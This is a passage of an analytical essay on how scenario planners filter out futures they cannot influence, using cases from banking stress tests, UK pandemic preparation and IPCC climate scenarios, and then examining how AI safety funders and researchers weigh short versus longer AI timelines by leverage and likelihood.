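One tradition of scenario planning, the French school known as La Prospective, openly looks for things that the user of the scenarios can influence. Hughes contrasts this school, founded in 1957, with RAND, which planned American strategy around events outside its control. Bertrand de Jouvenel described what the French planners looked for as "points of fulcrum on which we can exert pressure". The approach suited them because their main user was the French government and their subject was France. A mid-sized country that used it to study a race between two great powers would find few things it could influence and might conclude that there was nothing to study.

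Crawford, a researcher on scenario planning, reports a similar contrast from earlier reviews, in which planners select futures by plausibility in intuitive logics, by preference in La Prospective and by probability in a third approach. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), by Börjeson and colleagues, classifies scenarios by whether the user wants to know what will happen, what can happen, or how someone can reach a particular target. Only the last requires the user to have any influence. A unit asked what AI might do by 2035 is being asked one of the first two questions, so it would be answering the wrong question if it dropped a fast takeoff because the ministry can't affect it.

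The table sets out how some common criteria treat a future that is likely but that the planners can't prevent.

| Criterion | Who describes it | Effect on such a future |
|---|---|---|
| High impact and high uncertainty | Wright and Goodwin | Keeps it |
| Predetermined elements | Wack | Puts it in every scenario, if the evidence is strong enough |
| The most probable scenario becomes the base case | McKinsey | Makes it the main case if it is the likeliest |
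| Plausibility and internal consistency | Chermack and colleagues | Keeps it if the team can trace how it would come about |
| Relevance to the organisation's decisions | Chermack and colleagues; Wack | Keeps it if the team considers adaptation, and may drop it otherwise |
| Points where the user has influence | Hughes, on La Prospective | Tends to drop it |

Planners can hardly do without relevance as a criterion, but it is the one most open to abuse. In the sequel to his first article, Wack (1985) recalls telling a well-known futurist that a set of six scenarios was beautifully written but "impenetrable". He also thought Shell's six scenarios of 1972 were far too many. He wanted scenarios to connect events outside the company with managers' deepest concerns, because managers would ignore scenarios that didn't.

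But Wack's team used relevance mainly to decide how to present a future. Its 1973 scenarios looked much like the A family of the year before, but the team now told refiners what an oil shock would do to refining. The ministry's unit used relevance to decide whether to include a fast takeoff at all. It could instead have asked what a hospital manager or a grid operator would need to know about one.

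Planners can also keep a future in the final set but then pass over it when they choose what to do. Schoemaker and Phadnis describe a chemical producer they call Alchemy, which tested its supply chain strategy for the Asia-Pacific region against four scenarios around 2011. The company prioritized projects that could succeed in several of them. By the middle of 2014, those projects were advancing smoothly, and the company was suspending projects that suited only one scenario.

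Counting the scenarios in which a plan does well is sensible when the scenarios are about equally likely and none is disastrous. However, it would count heavily against the ministry's Plan C, which had the highest expected value of the three plans, because Plan C did well only in a fast takeoff. Counting gives each scenario the same weight, so it tends to eliminate preparations for one likely and very damaging future. Methods for choosing robust plans need to allow for this.

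### How managers treat extreme and unwelcome scenarios

Managers often filter scenarios even when the planners have not. The McKinsey consultant reports that people who run businesses, when shown a range of scenarios, tend to choose one or two close to the present. They regard the extreme ones as a waste of time because "they won't happen" or because, if they do, "all bets are off".

The first reason is about likelihood, and the second is about influence over the outcome. Managers seem to treat them as interchangeable, so saying they can't influence an outcome could lead them to believe it is improbable. This observation comes from one consultant's career, without a count of how many managers gave either reason. He has shown the same habit himself. When oil cost $120 a barrel, he and his colleagues presented a scenario with oil at $70, and someone asked what would happen at $10. They called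 that unnecessarily radical, but the price soon fell below $50.

As a safeguard, he suggests looking for extreme events from the past 30 or 40 years and checking that the scenario set contains something comparable. This is a good test for recessions or pandemics, but it would do little to reveal a missing fast takeoff scenario, because nothing like a fast takeoff has happened.

A better documented case comes from NASA, in a study by González and Heracleous that Chermack and colleagues summarise. In 2005 the new director of the Johnson Space Center asked for a twenty-year strategy. A team chosen from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios that accounted for growing commercial and foreign space programmes. Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006 they rejected the team's scenarios and wrote their own, organised around destinations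 in space, as the centre's strategies had always been.

The leaders replaced scenarios about what outsiders might do with scenarios about where NASA might go. The summary attributes this to past success, cultural bias and the centre's power structure, though it looks like a preference for futures the leaders could control. The recorded objection was that the rejected scenarios were unrealistic. The rejection was not final, as the discussions revived the team's idea that the centre could link NASA with commercial and international partners, which eventually led to new alliances. One of the researchers had spent more than three decades inside NASA, which gave the study unusual access but also makes it one insider's interpretation of one organisation.

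Managers at an internet service provider that Kleiner worked with neglected a future in which they had a good deal of leverage, apparently because they didn't like it. At the height of the dot-com boom, he helped the company write four scenarios. In three, success came easily. In the fourth, "Gruel", investors stopped funding internet companies, and Kleiner could not get the managers to take it seriously. The company could have prepared for Gruel by saving cash, spending less and looking for short-term revenue, and Kleiner thinks it might have survived if it had.

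Schoemaker and Phadnis add an example in which a lack of usefulness does seem to have been the obstacle. Planners at a city water utility wrote varied scenarios of supply and demand, but most operational managers did not know what to do with them. When someone proposed another exercise ten years later, few people wanted to take part.

The largest sample here comes from Wade and colleagues (also summarised by Chermack and colleagues), who examined public climate reporting by 24 major Australian companies in six sectors exposed to climate risk. Most companies gave little detail about how they built or used their scenarios, and only some showed concrete changes in investment, business model or risk management. Their temperature projections and data varied so much that they had room to pick favourable futures. But public reports can't show why a company chose a scenario, and companies may do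 more than they disclose. Like the smaller cases, the study shows that organisations neglect scenarios, but it doesn't establish that they do so because they feel powerless.

### Whether scenario methods reduce bias

Wright and Goodwin's review comes closest to explaining how neglecting a danger might turn into disbelieving it. They draw on Bazerman and Watkins's work on disasters that leaders could have foreseen. Preventive measures cost money now, their benefits are vague and distant, and nobody gets credit for a disaster that didn't happen. Wright and Goodwin suggest that these motives can lead people to deny that the event might occur and plan as if its probability were far lower than it is. They ask whether airlines would have paid for armoured cockpit doors before the attacks of September 11, 2001. On this account, people come to doubt a danger because acting on it is expensive, rather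 than because nothing can be done about it. Wright and Goodwin offer this as an interpretation and don't measure the size of the effect.

Much of the evidence they review concerns forecasting rather than the choice of scenarios. The political scientist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions by some 280 experts on the political and economic futures of about 60 countries. The experts usually did no better than simple statistical models, and they tended to explain away their mistakes, for instance by saying that the event had almost happened. Research in four British companies found that managers who adjusted statistical forecasts by hand were too optimistic. These findings are good reasons to distrust an official who confidently calls a fast takeoff either far-fetched or likely, but they don't show that people are more optimistic about futures they can't control.

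Wright and Goodwin judge that scenario planning, done properly, brings up possibilities that people have a motive to ignore. Once a team has written out how an unwelcome event could happen, its members find the event harder to deny, particularly if outsiders take part. But the method can fail to challenge participants' existing assumptions, and it can make them overconfident. People who imagine a causal chain of events tend to judge the whole chain more likely than the probabilities of its parts justify. Wright and Goodwin also warn that participants may discount high-impact events that the chosen chains don't lead to.

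So the choice of scenarios may itself change what people believe. If the ministry's officials spend an afternoon working through four vivid stories, they may come to see those four as more probable and the fast takeoff they left out as less probable, even if they dropped it only because they could do nothing about it. This is an inference from laboratory findings about imagined events. Researchers could test it fairly easily by asking officials for their probabilities before and after such a meeting. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward*, a review of attempts to evaluate scenarios, ends by describing where researchers need more evidence.

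Wright and Goodwin propose working backwards as a partial remedy. The team starts with its organisation's objectives rather than present trends, and estimates the worst and best results it could get. It then makes both more extreme and asks whether any circumstances could produce them. It repeats this until the results become implausible, and writes down why. Wright and Goodwin cite research by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), in which people thought of more causes for an event when they imagined it had already happened. For the ministry, the starting point might be "in 2030 the hospitals stopped working for a month". A team that began there could arrive at a fast takeoff without first deciding whether it could stop one, and would already be considering the effect on hospitals.

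This produces more futures than anyone can plan for. Specialists in crisis management advise organisations to prepare for a varied portfolio of crises, arguing that the most dangerous ones are those nobody was thinking about. Wright and Goodwin reply that no organisation can prepare for every possible scenario, and that the crisis literature contains neither an estimate of what such preparation is worth nor a systematic way to rank crises. They recommend flexible and diversified organisations instead, but the ministry's unit would still have to decide how much of its afternoon to spend on a fast takeoff.

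## Has this kind of filtering hidden likely futures in other fields?

Critics have accused banks, public health officials and climate scientists of neglecting a likely future, and all three fields left better records than most companies' scenario exercises do. Filtering for actionability is to blame only if planners neglected a future, that future was reasonably likely, and they neglected it because they thought they could do nothing about it. The third condition is the hardest to establish, because planners seldom write down why they left something out.

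### Why banks ran mild stress tests

A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a bad scenario, such as a deep recession. Large banks ran these tests for years before 2008, and several of those banks then failed or needed rescuing. Haldane (2009), then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, recalls in his speech *Why banks failed the stress test* a seminar that officials held with banks a few years before the crisis. The officials found the banks' test scenarios very modest and asked why. One banker replied that staff had "absolutely no incentive" to run severe tests and show them to management, because in a shock that bad staff would probably lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the authorities would have to save the bank and others like it anyway.

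The banker made the equal-payoff argument from an employee's point of view. Suppose a risk analyst gets a bonus worth 10 points in a normal year and nothing in a crash, and running a severe test subtracts 1 point for effort and unpopularity. The analyst scores 9 in a normal year and −1 in a crash with the test, compared with 10 and 0 without it, so the test leaves the analyst 1 point worse off however likely the crash is.

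The bank had far more influence than the analyst, because it could hold more capital or make fewer risky loans if it knew how much it stood to lose. But the prospect of a government rescue gave it less reason to do so. A government can promise to let a failing bank collapse, but few people will believe the promise if the collapse would bring down other banks too. Haldane points out that the banks whose failure would do the most damage therefore had the least reason to manage their risks.

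The neglected future was reasonably likely. British regulators required banks to simulate a shock severe enough to occur only once in 25 years. In 2007, the worst GDP result of the previous 25 years was a fall of 1.4 percent, but in records going back to 1857, the average one-in-25-year result was a fall of 3.8 percent. A shock with a 4 percent chance of occurring each year has about a one in three chance of occurring within a decade.

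Haldane also gives explanations that don't involve a lack of influence. One is "disaster myopia", in which people judge a disaster less likely the longer ago the last one happened, and eventually treat its probability as zero. Banks built the same error into their models by fitting them to the calm decade before the crisis, when British GDP growth varied about a quarter as much as it had over the long run. Anyone who used that decade's data in 2007 to price insurance against British shares falling by half would have charged nearly 90 percent too little. Another explanation is that a bank's losses depended on which other banks got into trouble, and no single bank had the information to work that out. In good years, risk managers also tended to lose arguments with colleagues who were making the profits.

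The banker never claimed that a crash was improbable, and people with disaster myopia can forget the last crash without feeling powerless. So the speech describes both disbelief and neglect caused by a lack of influence, but doesn't show that one led to the other. The evidence for such neglect is thin, because it is one unnamed banker's remark as an official remembered it. Haldane thinks events proved the banker right, because the bonuses disappeared and the government did rescue the banks. That confirms what the banker expected to happen in a crash, but not that other banks ran mild tests for the same reason.

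Some banks later told officials that a new stress test would take months, because they ran them only once a year to satisfy regulators. Haldane concludes that these banks were using the tests to manage regulation rather than risk. He proposes that the authorities design common scenarios. He also proposes that banks start from their own collapse and look for what could cause it, much as Wright and Goodwin recommend for scenario planners. Officials may not choose scenarios much better than banks, though, since Haldane admits that the tests regulators required before the crisis also relied too heavily on the calm decade.

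### What Britain rehearsed before Covid-19

British officials wrote a plan for a flu pandemic in 2011. According to City AM's *Covid-19 Inquiry*, a public inquiry found that the plan was outdated and hard to adapt, and that the government virtually abandoned it as soon as a pandemic arrived. Before Covid-19, nobody had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory social distancing or lockdowns. Officials had not considered a pandemic of a new disease that would require contact tracing as a first step to controlling it.

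It is hard to quantify how likely that future was. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024), Baroness Hallett warns that there will be another pandemic and that the experts don't regard it as a question of "if". However, she was speaking after Covid-19 and about pandemics in general. The 2003 SARS outbreak is a better reason to think officials should have considered this future, because a new coronavirus spread to many countries and health authorities stopped it largely by tracing and isolating cases.

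Hallett said the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" because it focused on influenza (quoted in Ireland, 2024, *UK Government 'failed citizens' with lack of preparation for COVID-19 pandemic*). It sounds like officials expected, out of habit, that the next pandemic would resemble the kind they had planned for.

They may also have underestimated how much they could influence a virus's spread. Planners who believe that a new virus will infect much of the population whatever the government does have good reason to prepare hospitals and mortuaries, but little reason to rehearse contact tracing. That belief is fairly reasonable for flu, which people often pass on within a few days of catching it, leaving tracers little time. It was a poor guide to Covid-19, which Britain and many other countries slowed in 2020 with lockdowns and distancing, though these measures caused great hardship.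 The inquiry's findings fit both explanations, and the two could reinforce each other, since a planner who has only flu in mind will more easily believe that nobody can stop a virus from spreading.

If this second explanation is right, British planners did plan for a pandemic, but they prepared to adapt to widespread infection and neglected ways to prevent it. AI safety discussion tends to make the opposite mistake by neglecting adaptation.

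Such a mistake is hard to discover in advance. Officials don't rehearse measures they consider futile, so they never find out whether the measures would work. The inquiry recommended that the government write a new pandemic strategy and test it at least every three years with a nationwide exercise. Those exercises would reveal such a mistake only if they included some measures the planners doubted. The belief that an AI scenario would unfold too fast for us to affect could be untested in the same way.

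### Whether climate research neglects high warming

Researchers have tried to measure the neglect in climate research. In *Betting on the best case*, Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021) estimated which levels of warming researchers study, using reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. They counted every temperature in degrees Celsius in the main volumes of the IPCC's fifth assessment and in its special reports up to 2020. They then compared the counts with estimates of how likely each level of warming is at a given concentration of carbon dioxide, from *Climate Shock* (2015), a book by the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman.

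At 700 parts per million, warming of 3 °C or more has a probability of about two-thirds but accounts for just over 10 percent of the temperature mentions in the reports. Warming of 6 °C or more has a 10 percent probability but accounts for less than 1 percent of mentions. More than half of the mentions are of 1.5 °C. The reports discuss high warming even less than these figures suggest, because many mentions of high temperatures aren't about warming. For example, one of the only three mentions of 8 °C in one volume refers to the temperature that suits salmon.

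The size of the gap depends on the concentration assumed. Jehn and colleagues chose 700 parts per million because many standard scenarios exceed it by 2100, but they also estimate that the world would reach only 550 if governments carried out all their stated policies. At 550, the mentions and the probabilities overlap if the IPCC's special report on 1.5 °C, which governments had specifically requested, is left out. So the gap looks much less severe to someone who expects governments to do what they have announced.

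In a follow-up, *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures*, Jehn, Kemp and colleagues extended the count to IPCC reports published up to April 2022, which contain about 11,000 mentions. The first four assessments gave roughly equal attention to warming above and below 2 °C. The balance shifted toward lower temperatures in the fifth, and in the sixth only 14 percent of the mentions were above 2 °C. Estimates at the time put warming by 2100 at 2.5 to 2.9 °C under existing policies. Excluding the special report makes little difference here, lowering the share of mentions at 1.5 °C only from 49 to 45 percent.

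In the follow-up, Jehn and colleagues conclude that the main cause of the shift is probably the Paris Agreement of 2015, in which governments set goals of 2 °C and 1.5 °C. The shift began before Paris, in the fifth assessment of 2013 and 2014, but governments had already adopted the 2 °C goal in 2010. The follow-up also considers other explanations. Scientists have narrowed their estimates of how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually cause, but they have ruled out low values as well as high ones. The IPCC might have begun to write more about the near future, when less warming will have happened, but its last three assessments mention similar years. The earlier paper adds that the IPCC works by consensus, and that climate scientists may have become cautious after years of accusations of alarmism.

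Focusing on official targets resembles filtering for actionability, since people set targets for things they hope to influence. But nothing in either paper suggests that anyone neglected 3 °C of warming because they thought it was beyond influence. Governments can make that much warming less likely by cutting emissions, and they can adapt to it with sea walls and hardier crops. It seems more likely that the IPCC was answering what governments had asked, which was how to reach a target and what reaching it would mean, rather than how much warming to expect.

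It is also unclear how well counting mentions of temperatures measures research. When Jehn and colleagues posted *Betting on the best case* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, one commenter objected that studies of climate impacts mostly compare a low-emissions pathway with a very high one called RCP8.5, which implies 4 to 5 °C of warming. Counting mentions of RCP8.5 would have made high warming look thoroughly studied. Under the follow-up, Jehn and colleagues replied that mentions of RCP8.5 rose by only about 10 percent between the fifth and sixth assessments, while the shift in temperatures was much larger. Another commenter suggested checking how many mentions of 1.5 and 2 °C merely restate the Paris goals, an idea they liked and promised to look into. Without that check, the counts are good evidence of what IPCC reports cover but weaker evidence of what scientists study.

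### How a worst case became "business as usual"

RCP8.5 was an unlikely future that many people treated as the expected one, though its developers intended it as a worst case. In this pathway, greenhouse gases add 8.5 watts of heating per square metre by 2100. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) explain in *On the death of RCP8.5* that it came from around the 90th percentile of the baseline scenarios (those with no additional climate policy) available at the time. Coal use would grow fivefold and carbon dioxide emissions would triple by 2100.

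A scenario at the 90th percentile of a collection does not have a 10 percent chance of being exceeded because, as *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* points out, nobody designed the scenarios to be equally likely. Many people nevertheless presented RCP8.5, the worst case, as "business as usual". Hausfather and colleagues blame this partly on poor communication between the energy modellers who write scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. In 2017 two researchers questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for RCP8.5. In 2020 Hausfather and Peters argued in *Nature* that scientists should stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome, because clean energy was getting cheaper and coal use had levelled off.

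Other scientists disagreed. The climatologist Michael Mann responded the same month with a post titled *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), a rebuttal that reworked the commentary's headline. *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) defended the pathway on the grounds that its total emissions were within 1 percent of the historical record and that it best matched current and stated policies up to mid-century. It also called the pathway's emissions in 2100 highly plausible, but a close match to past emissions is weak support for that, since pathways that start close together can end far apart. Pielke and Ritchie (2021), in *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality*, went further than Hausfather and Peters and blamed the continued use of implausible scenarios on science's failure to correct itself.

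The people who design the scenarios now agree with the critics about plausibility. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, set out the pathways that climate models will use for the next IPCC assessment. They judge that emissions as high as those in RCP8.5's successor have become implausible, given the falling cost of renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emission trends. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, calculates that the new highest pathway would bring 3.3 °C of warming by 2100, compared with 4.7 °C for the old one and 2.9 °C if policies stayed at their 2025 level. He attributes only about 0.7 °C of the roughly 1.7 °C difference between the old worst case and current policies to real progress, and the rest to the old worst case never having been particularly likely.

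Climate modellers had good reasons to run RCP8.5 anyway. Gavin Schmidt (2026), in *Scenarios, schmenarios…*, explains that strong warming stands out from natural variation. The last IPCC assessment described a world 3 or 4 °C warmer by averaging model runs that had reached those temperatures, and enough models reached them only under the highest pathway. RCP8.5 was also useful for studying Greenland, because ice sheet models melted the ice more slowly than observers had measured, even under that pathway. If a model responds too weakly, an exaggerated scenario may produce a more realistic result. Pielke, commenting under the post, agreed that extreme scenarios have many legitimate scientific uses.

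Schmidt concedes that people outside climate modelling have misread the pathways. Banks and consultants have used them as predictions, and people planning adaptation have often assumed that a particular pathway was the most likely outcome. The health ministry made a similar mistake with its borrowed 60 percent. Climate modellers kept a future because it was useful to them, and others took its prominence to mean it was likely.

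RCP8.5 therefore isn't a case of filtering for actionability, but it supports one concern about such filtering, that the choice of scenarios can change what other people expect. It also suggests a risk in correcting the filter. If the ministry's unit put a vivid account of a fast takeoff in its file without giving a probability, the next reader might take it for the official forecast.

The new climate pathways come with warnings against this. Van Vuuren and colleagues assign no probabilities, because they think any method of doing so requires subjective judgements that climate researchers don't share. They do expect people to consider the highest and lowest pathways less likely than those in between, but they warn readers not to treat the medium pathway as the most likely and acknowledge that the real future could fall outside the whole range. These warnings may not be enough, since RCP8.5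 also began as a worst case and many of its users forgot that.

Official targets and a convenient worst case may have drawn attention away from the outcomes in between. In the discussion of the follow-up paper, one of its authors placed the research gap mainly between 2 and 3.5 °C, a range that includes the 2.9 °C now estimated for current policies. The gap is probably not very large, because mentions of RCP4.5, a middle pathway with emissions roughly similar to those under current policies, stayed about the same between the last two assessments.

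### Which cases involved a lack of influence

| Case | What planners or researchers neglected | How likely it was | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Banks before 2008** | A severe recession or financial crisis | About 4 percent a year for a one-in-25-year shock | Staff and banks gained little by preparing, and memories of earlier crises had faded |
| **Britain before Covid-19** | Controlling the spread of a new disease other than flu | No estimate, but SARS was a recent precedent | Planners focused on flu, and may have thought they couldn't stop a virus from spreading |
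| **IPCC reports** | Warming above 2 °C | More likely than not under existing policies | Governments had set targets of 1.5 and 2 °C |
| **RCP8.5** | The difference between a worst case and a forecast | The worst case itself was unlikely | The pathway was useful to modellers, and its users misunderstood it |

The banks are the clearest example of filtering for actionability, but their staff lacked influence largely because of how banks paid them and how governments were expected to treat failing banks. Better scenarios alone would not have changed that. The pandemic case may be another example, if British planners really believed they couldn't slow a new virus. The two climate cases have other causes. None of the four includes a record of how likely planners thought a future was before and after they set it aside, so none can show that planners came to think a future was unlikely because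 they felt powerless to change it.

We also can't tell from these cases how often the filter does harm. People investigated the banks and the pandemic plan because disaster struck. If a planner sensibly drops a hopeless future and it never arrives, nobody investigates the decision or counts the time it saved.

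## How do tractability arguments decide which AI timelines to work on?

People who fund or do AI safety work can't prepare for every future, because their money is limited and each of them has only one career. Unlike the bankers and the pandemic planners, several have published their reasons and even their numbers. Much of their reasoning comes from cause prioritization, the practice of comparing whole problems, such as malaria and nuclear war, by how much good extra resources would do.

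### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The usual framework gives each problem three scores, and each score is a ratio:

- Importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra money spent

When a planner multiplies the three factors, both percentages cancel, and the result is the good done per unit of extra money. Suppose the ministry's country spends £5 million a year preparing hospitals for a sudden AI shock. Suppose also that solving 1 percent of the problem is worth 10 points, and that each 1 percent increase in spending solves 0.2 percent of it. An extra £50,000 is a 1 percent increase, so it gains 2 points. If the country already spent £50 million, the same £50,000 would be a 0.1 percent increase and would gain only 0.2 points.

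Likelihood is not one of the three factors. If the 10 points assume that the shock happens, the 2 points measure leverage, and the planner still has to multiply them by the probability of the shock. Some people include that probability in importance instead. Either method works, as long as the planner counts the probability exactly once.

In a 2022 post linked from the EA Forum's *Tractability* page, Thomas Kwa argues that most problems differ in tractability by no more than about 100 times. He starts from a typical problem, which one doubling of resources has a 10 percent chance of solving. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same chance. Kwa thinks that many resources would give humanity a better than 10 percent chance on most solvable problems. If a problem were ten times more tractable than the typical one, a single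 doubling would almost certainly solve it, and such opportunities are rare.

If Kwa is right, low tractability is a weaker reason to drop a future than it seems. Suppose two futures have equal stakes and are equally neglected, but one is 50 percent likely and the other 5 percent. A planner who works on the second because the first is "intractable" is claiming that the first is less than a tenth as tractable as the second. That could be true, but it is a large claim that needs support.

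The argument assumes logarithmic returns, so each doubling of resources solves about the same share of a problem. Critics call this a default assumption for people who know little about the problem. In early 2020, for example, doubling the money for a Covid vaccine from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, while doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made an appreciable difference. A very neglected field may also have no organisations able to spend a donation. Kwa also allows exceptions for problems that are unsolvable even in theory and for those that nobody has a plan to solve, such as teleportation.

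The argument that a scenario is "too fast for us to affect" would have to be an exception of that kind. It may be one for some parts of a fast takeoff, since nobody has a proven way to correct a misaligned system within a few weeks. The argument is much less convincing for hospitals, where people already know how to install backup systems and practice working without computers.

If returns are logarithmic, a community dividing a fixed budget among several futures should spend on each in proportion to its likelihood times its stakes times its tractability. Call that product *w*ᵢ for future *i*, and the amount spent on it *x*ᵢ. An extra pound spent on future *i* then gains an amount proportional to *w*ᵢ/*x*ᵢ. The community does best when moving a pound from one future to another would gain nothing, which happens when *x*ᵢ is proportional to *w*ᵢ. So a future that is ten times as likely as another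 should get ten times the money, other things being equal, and only a future with zero likelihood, stakes or tractability should get none. An individual can still reasonably spend a whole career on the future that others have neglected most. The formula is least reliable at very low spending, where the first pounds may achieve nothing.

### A model that multiplies likelihood in

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, applied logarithmic returns to the date when AI arrives. He compared safety work for AI that comes "soon", within 20 years, with work for AI that comes "later", in the 50 years after that. As in his argument with Ord about fast takeoffs, the soon problem will receive less work in total, so each extra piece counts for more. In his first model, the value of extra work on the soon problem (S) relative to the later one (L) is

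v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the likelihood of facing the problem, n is how relevant today's work will be, and r is the total effort the problem will eventually receive. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford estimated the three ratios, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, extra work on the soon problem was worth about three times as much as extra work on the later one, even though the median respondent thought AI was more than four times as likely to come later.

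A second model assumes that work done now attracts more work in future. Total effort on each problem then grows exponentially, and the third ratio becomes the work done so far on the later problem divided by the work done so far on the sooner one. The median for this ratio was 3, and 0.22 × 3 is 0.66, which is below 1, so work on the later problem ranks higher. Cotton-Barratt intended the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

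With so few respondents, the results are fragile. Combining the lowest estimate of each ratio in the first model gives 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that both problems deserve attention and, tentatively, that people should do more about early AI. He also noted that a large research effort on early AI might convey confidence that AI was coming soon, and then look silly if it didn't. Many people similarly misread RCP8.5, a high-emissions climate scenario, as a forecast.

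### Leverage in 2027, 2035 and 2045

Cotton-Barratt used "soon" to mean by 2035. By January 2026, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor were treating 2035 as a medium timeline in Forethought's note on short timelines. They compare three scenarios, in which developers fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and deliberately leave out the probability of each scenario.

In the 2027 scenario, a current American front-runner very probably gets there first, in a world much like today's. By 2045 China is about as likely as the United States to lead, and AI safety researchers have had almost two more decades to learn and to raise money. MacAskill and Taylor then separate two ways of doing good:

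- Takeover impact = reduction in the chance of AI takeover × value of the future if there is no takeover
- Trajectory impact = improvement in the value of that future × chance of avoiding takeover

They mainly object that people who favour working on short timelines usually consider only the first term of the first product. Preventing a takeover achieves less if a small group of people then seizes power. To estimate how good the future would be without a takeover, they therefore multiply four probabilities, each of which assumes that things went well on the rows above it.

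| | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| **No tiny group (under 20 people) controls nearly all resources** | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| **No other catastrophe, such as a great-power war or an engineered pandemic** | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| **Enough people with good enough values hold power** | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
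| **They reflect well and manage to cooperate** | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
| **Value of the future without AI takeover** | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

A value of 1 would mean a future close to the best possible. Taylor's first figure shows how the estimates work. On short timelines, she gives the United States an 85 percent chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that nobody could resist it, and China a 10 percent chance. She puts the risk of extreme concentration of power at 22 percent if the United States gains that advantage and about 50 percent if China does. The combined risk is about 24 percent, which leaves a 76 percent chance of avoiding such concentration. By 2045, she thinks a coup in the United States is much less likely but a Chinese lead is much more likely, so the two changes roughly offset. She calls her figures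 in the next three rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure of his in the fourth row.

Taylor's last column seems to contain a small slip, because her four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14. The order of the three dates is the same with either figure.

MacAskill's estimates of the future's value are three to five times lower than Taylor's, largely because he is much more pessimistic about whose values will prevail. That disagreement hardly affects the advice, which depends only on the ratio between the estimates for each date. The future is worth 1.29 times as much on the 2035 timeline as on the 2027 one by Taylor's estimate, and 1.54 times as much by MacAskill's. Someone who could cut the risk of a takeover by 1 percentage point on the 2035 timeline would therefore have more leverage on the 2027 timeline only if they could cut the risk there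 by at least about 1.3 points on Taylor's figures, or 1.5 on MacAskill's.

MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would plausibly pass this test, and advise them to work on short timelines, where skilled people are scarce and each can do a lot. Money is harder to use on those timelines, because nobody can sensibly spend tens of billions of dollars before new organisations exist and new researchers have trained. They therefore advise funders to concentrate on timelines nearer 2035. They report that the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10 to 25 percent a year, and at that rate its resources would grow roughly twofold to sixfold between 2027 and 2035. A slower takeoff might also give funders a period when they could hire many human-level AI workers that people still control.

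For people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend focusing on longer timelines, such as 2045. They expect the chance of avoiding a takeover to be higher on longer timelines, so improvements are more likely to matter.

The least certain part of the argument is how much risk a researcher could remove in each scenario, which determines whether that researcher passes the 29 percent test. MacAskill and Taylor do not estimate this. They also warn that if they had made their existing estimates on a different day, they could easily have found that the future is most valuable on short timelines. Funders would then lose one of the main reasons for preferring 2035. MacAskill and Taylor ask readers to take away the idea of counting the value of the future, rather than the figures.

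### What happens when a reader multiplies by likelihood

A reader who wants to act on the note has to put p back. For someone working to prevent takeover, 2027 is then the better choice only if

risk removed in 2027 ÷ risk removed in 2035 > (likelihood of 2035 ÷ likelihood of 2027) × 1.29

with 1.54 in place of 1.29 for MacAskill's estimates. Let each date stand for the period since the previous one, and consider two readers. The first gives full automation a 30 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 45 percent chance of arriving between 2028 and 2035. The second gives those periods 5 and 50 percent.

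| | Leverage alone | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold with Taylor's values** | 1.3 | 1.9 | 12.9 |
| **Threshold with MacAskill's values** | 1.5 | 2.3 | 15.4 |

The first reader might still choose 2027, but the second almost certainly should not. The difference between these two readers matters far more than that between Taylor and MacAskill, so what the note leaves out can easily decide the question.

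Published forecasts could support both readers. Jack Clark of Anthropic gives full automation of AI research about a 30 percent chance by the end of 2027 and 60 percent by the end of 2028, according to gentic.news' *Anthropic's Jack Clark*, an AI-generated news summary. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a deliberately conservative model whose median date for more than 99 percent automation is late 2032. Redwood Research's estimate of a bit below 30 percent runs to the end of 2028, a year longer than the note's short scenario.

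A reader also has to check that the forecast and the leverage estimate are about the same event. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, but for a milestone that concerns only software engineering. It is reached when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. FutureSearch gives a roughly 31 percent probability that Google DeepMind will report crossing its own thresholds for automated machine-learning research by the end of 2027. Multiplying either figure by MacAskill and Taylor's leverage estimates would combine numbers about different events.

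Trevor Levin does a calculation of this kind in the newsletter Multiplier. He starts with a judgement from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research about when people will make the most important decisions about AI, then multiplies each period's share of those decisions by how much leverage a person has during that period.

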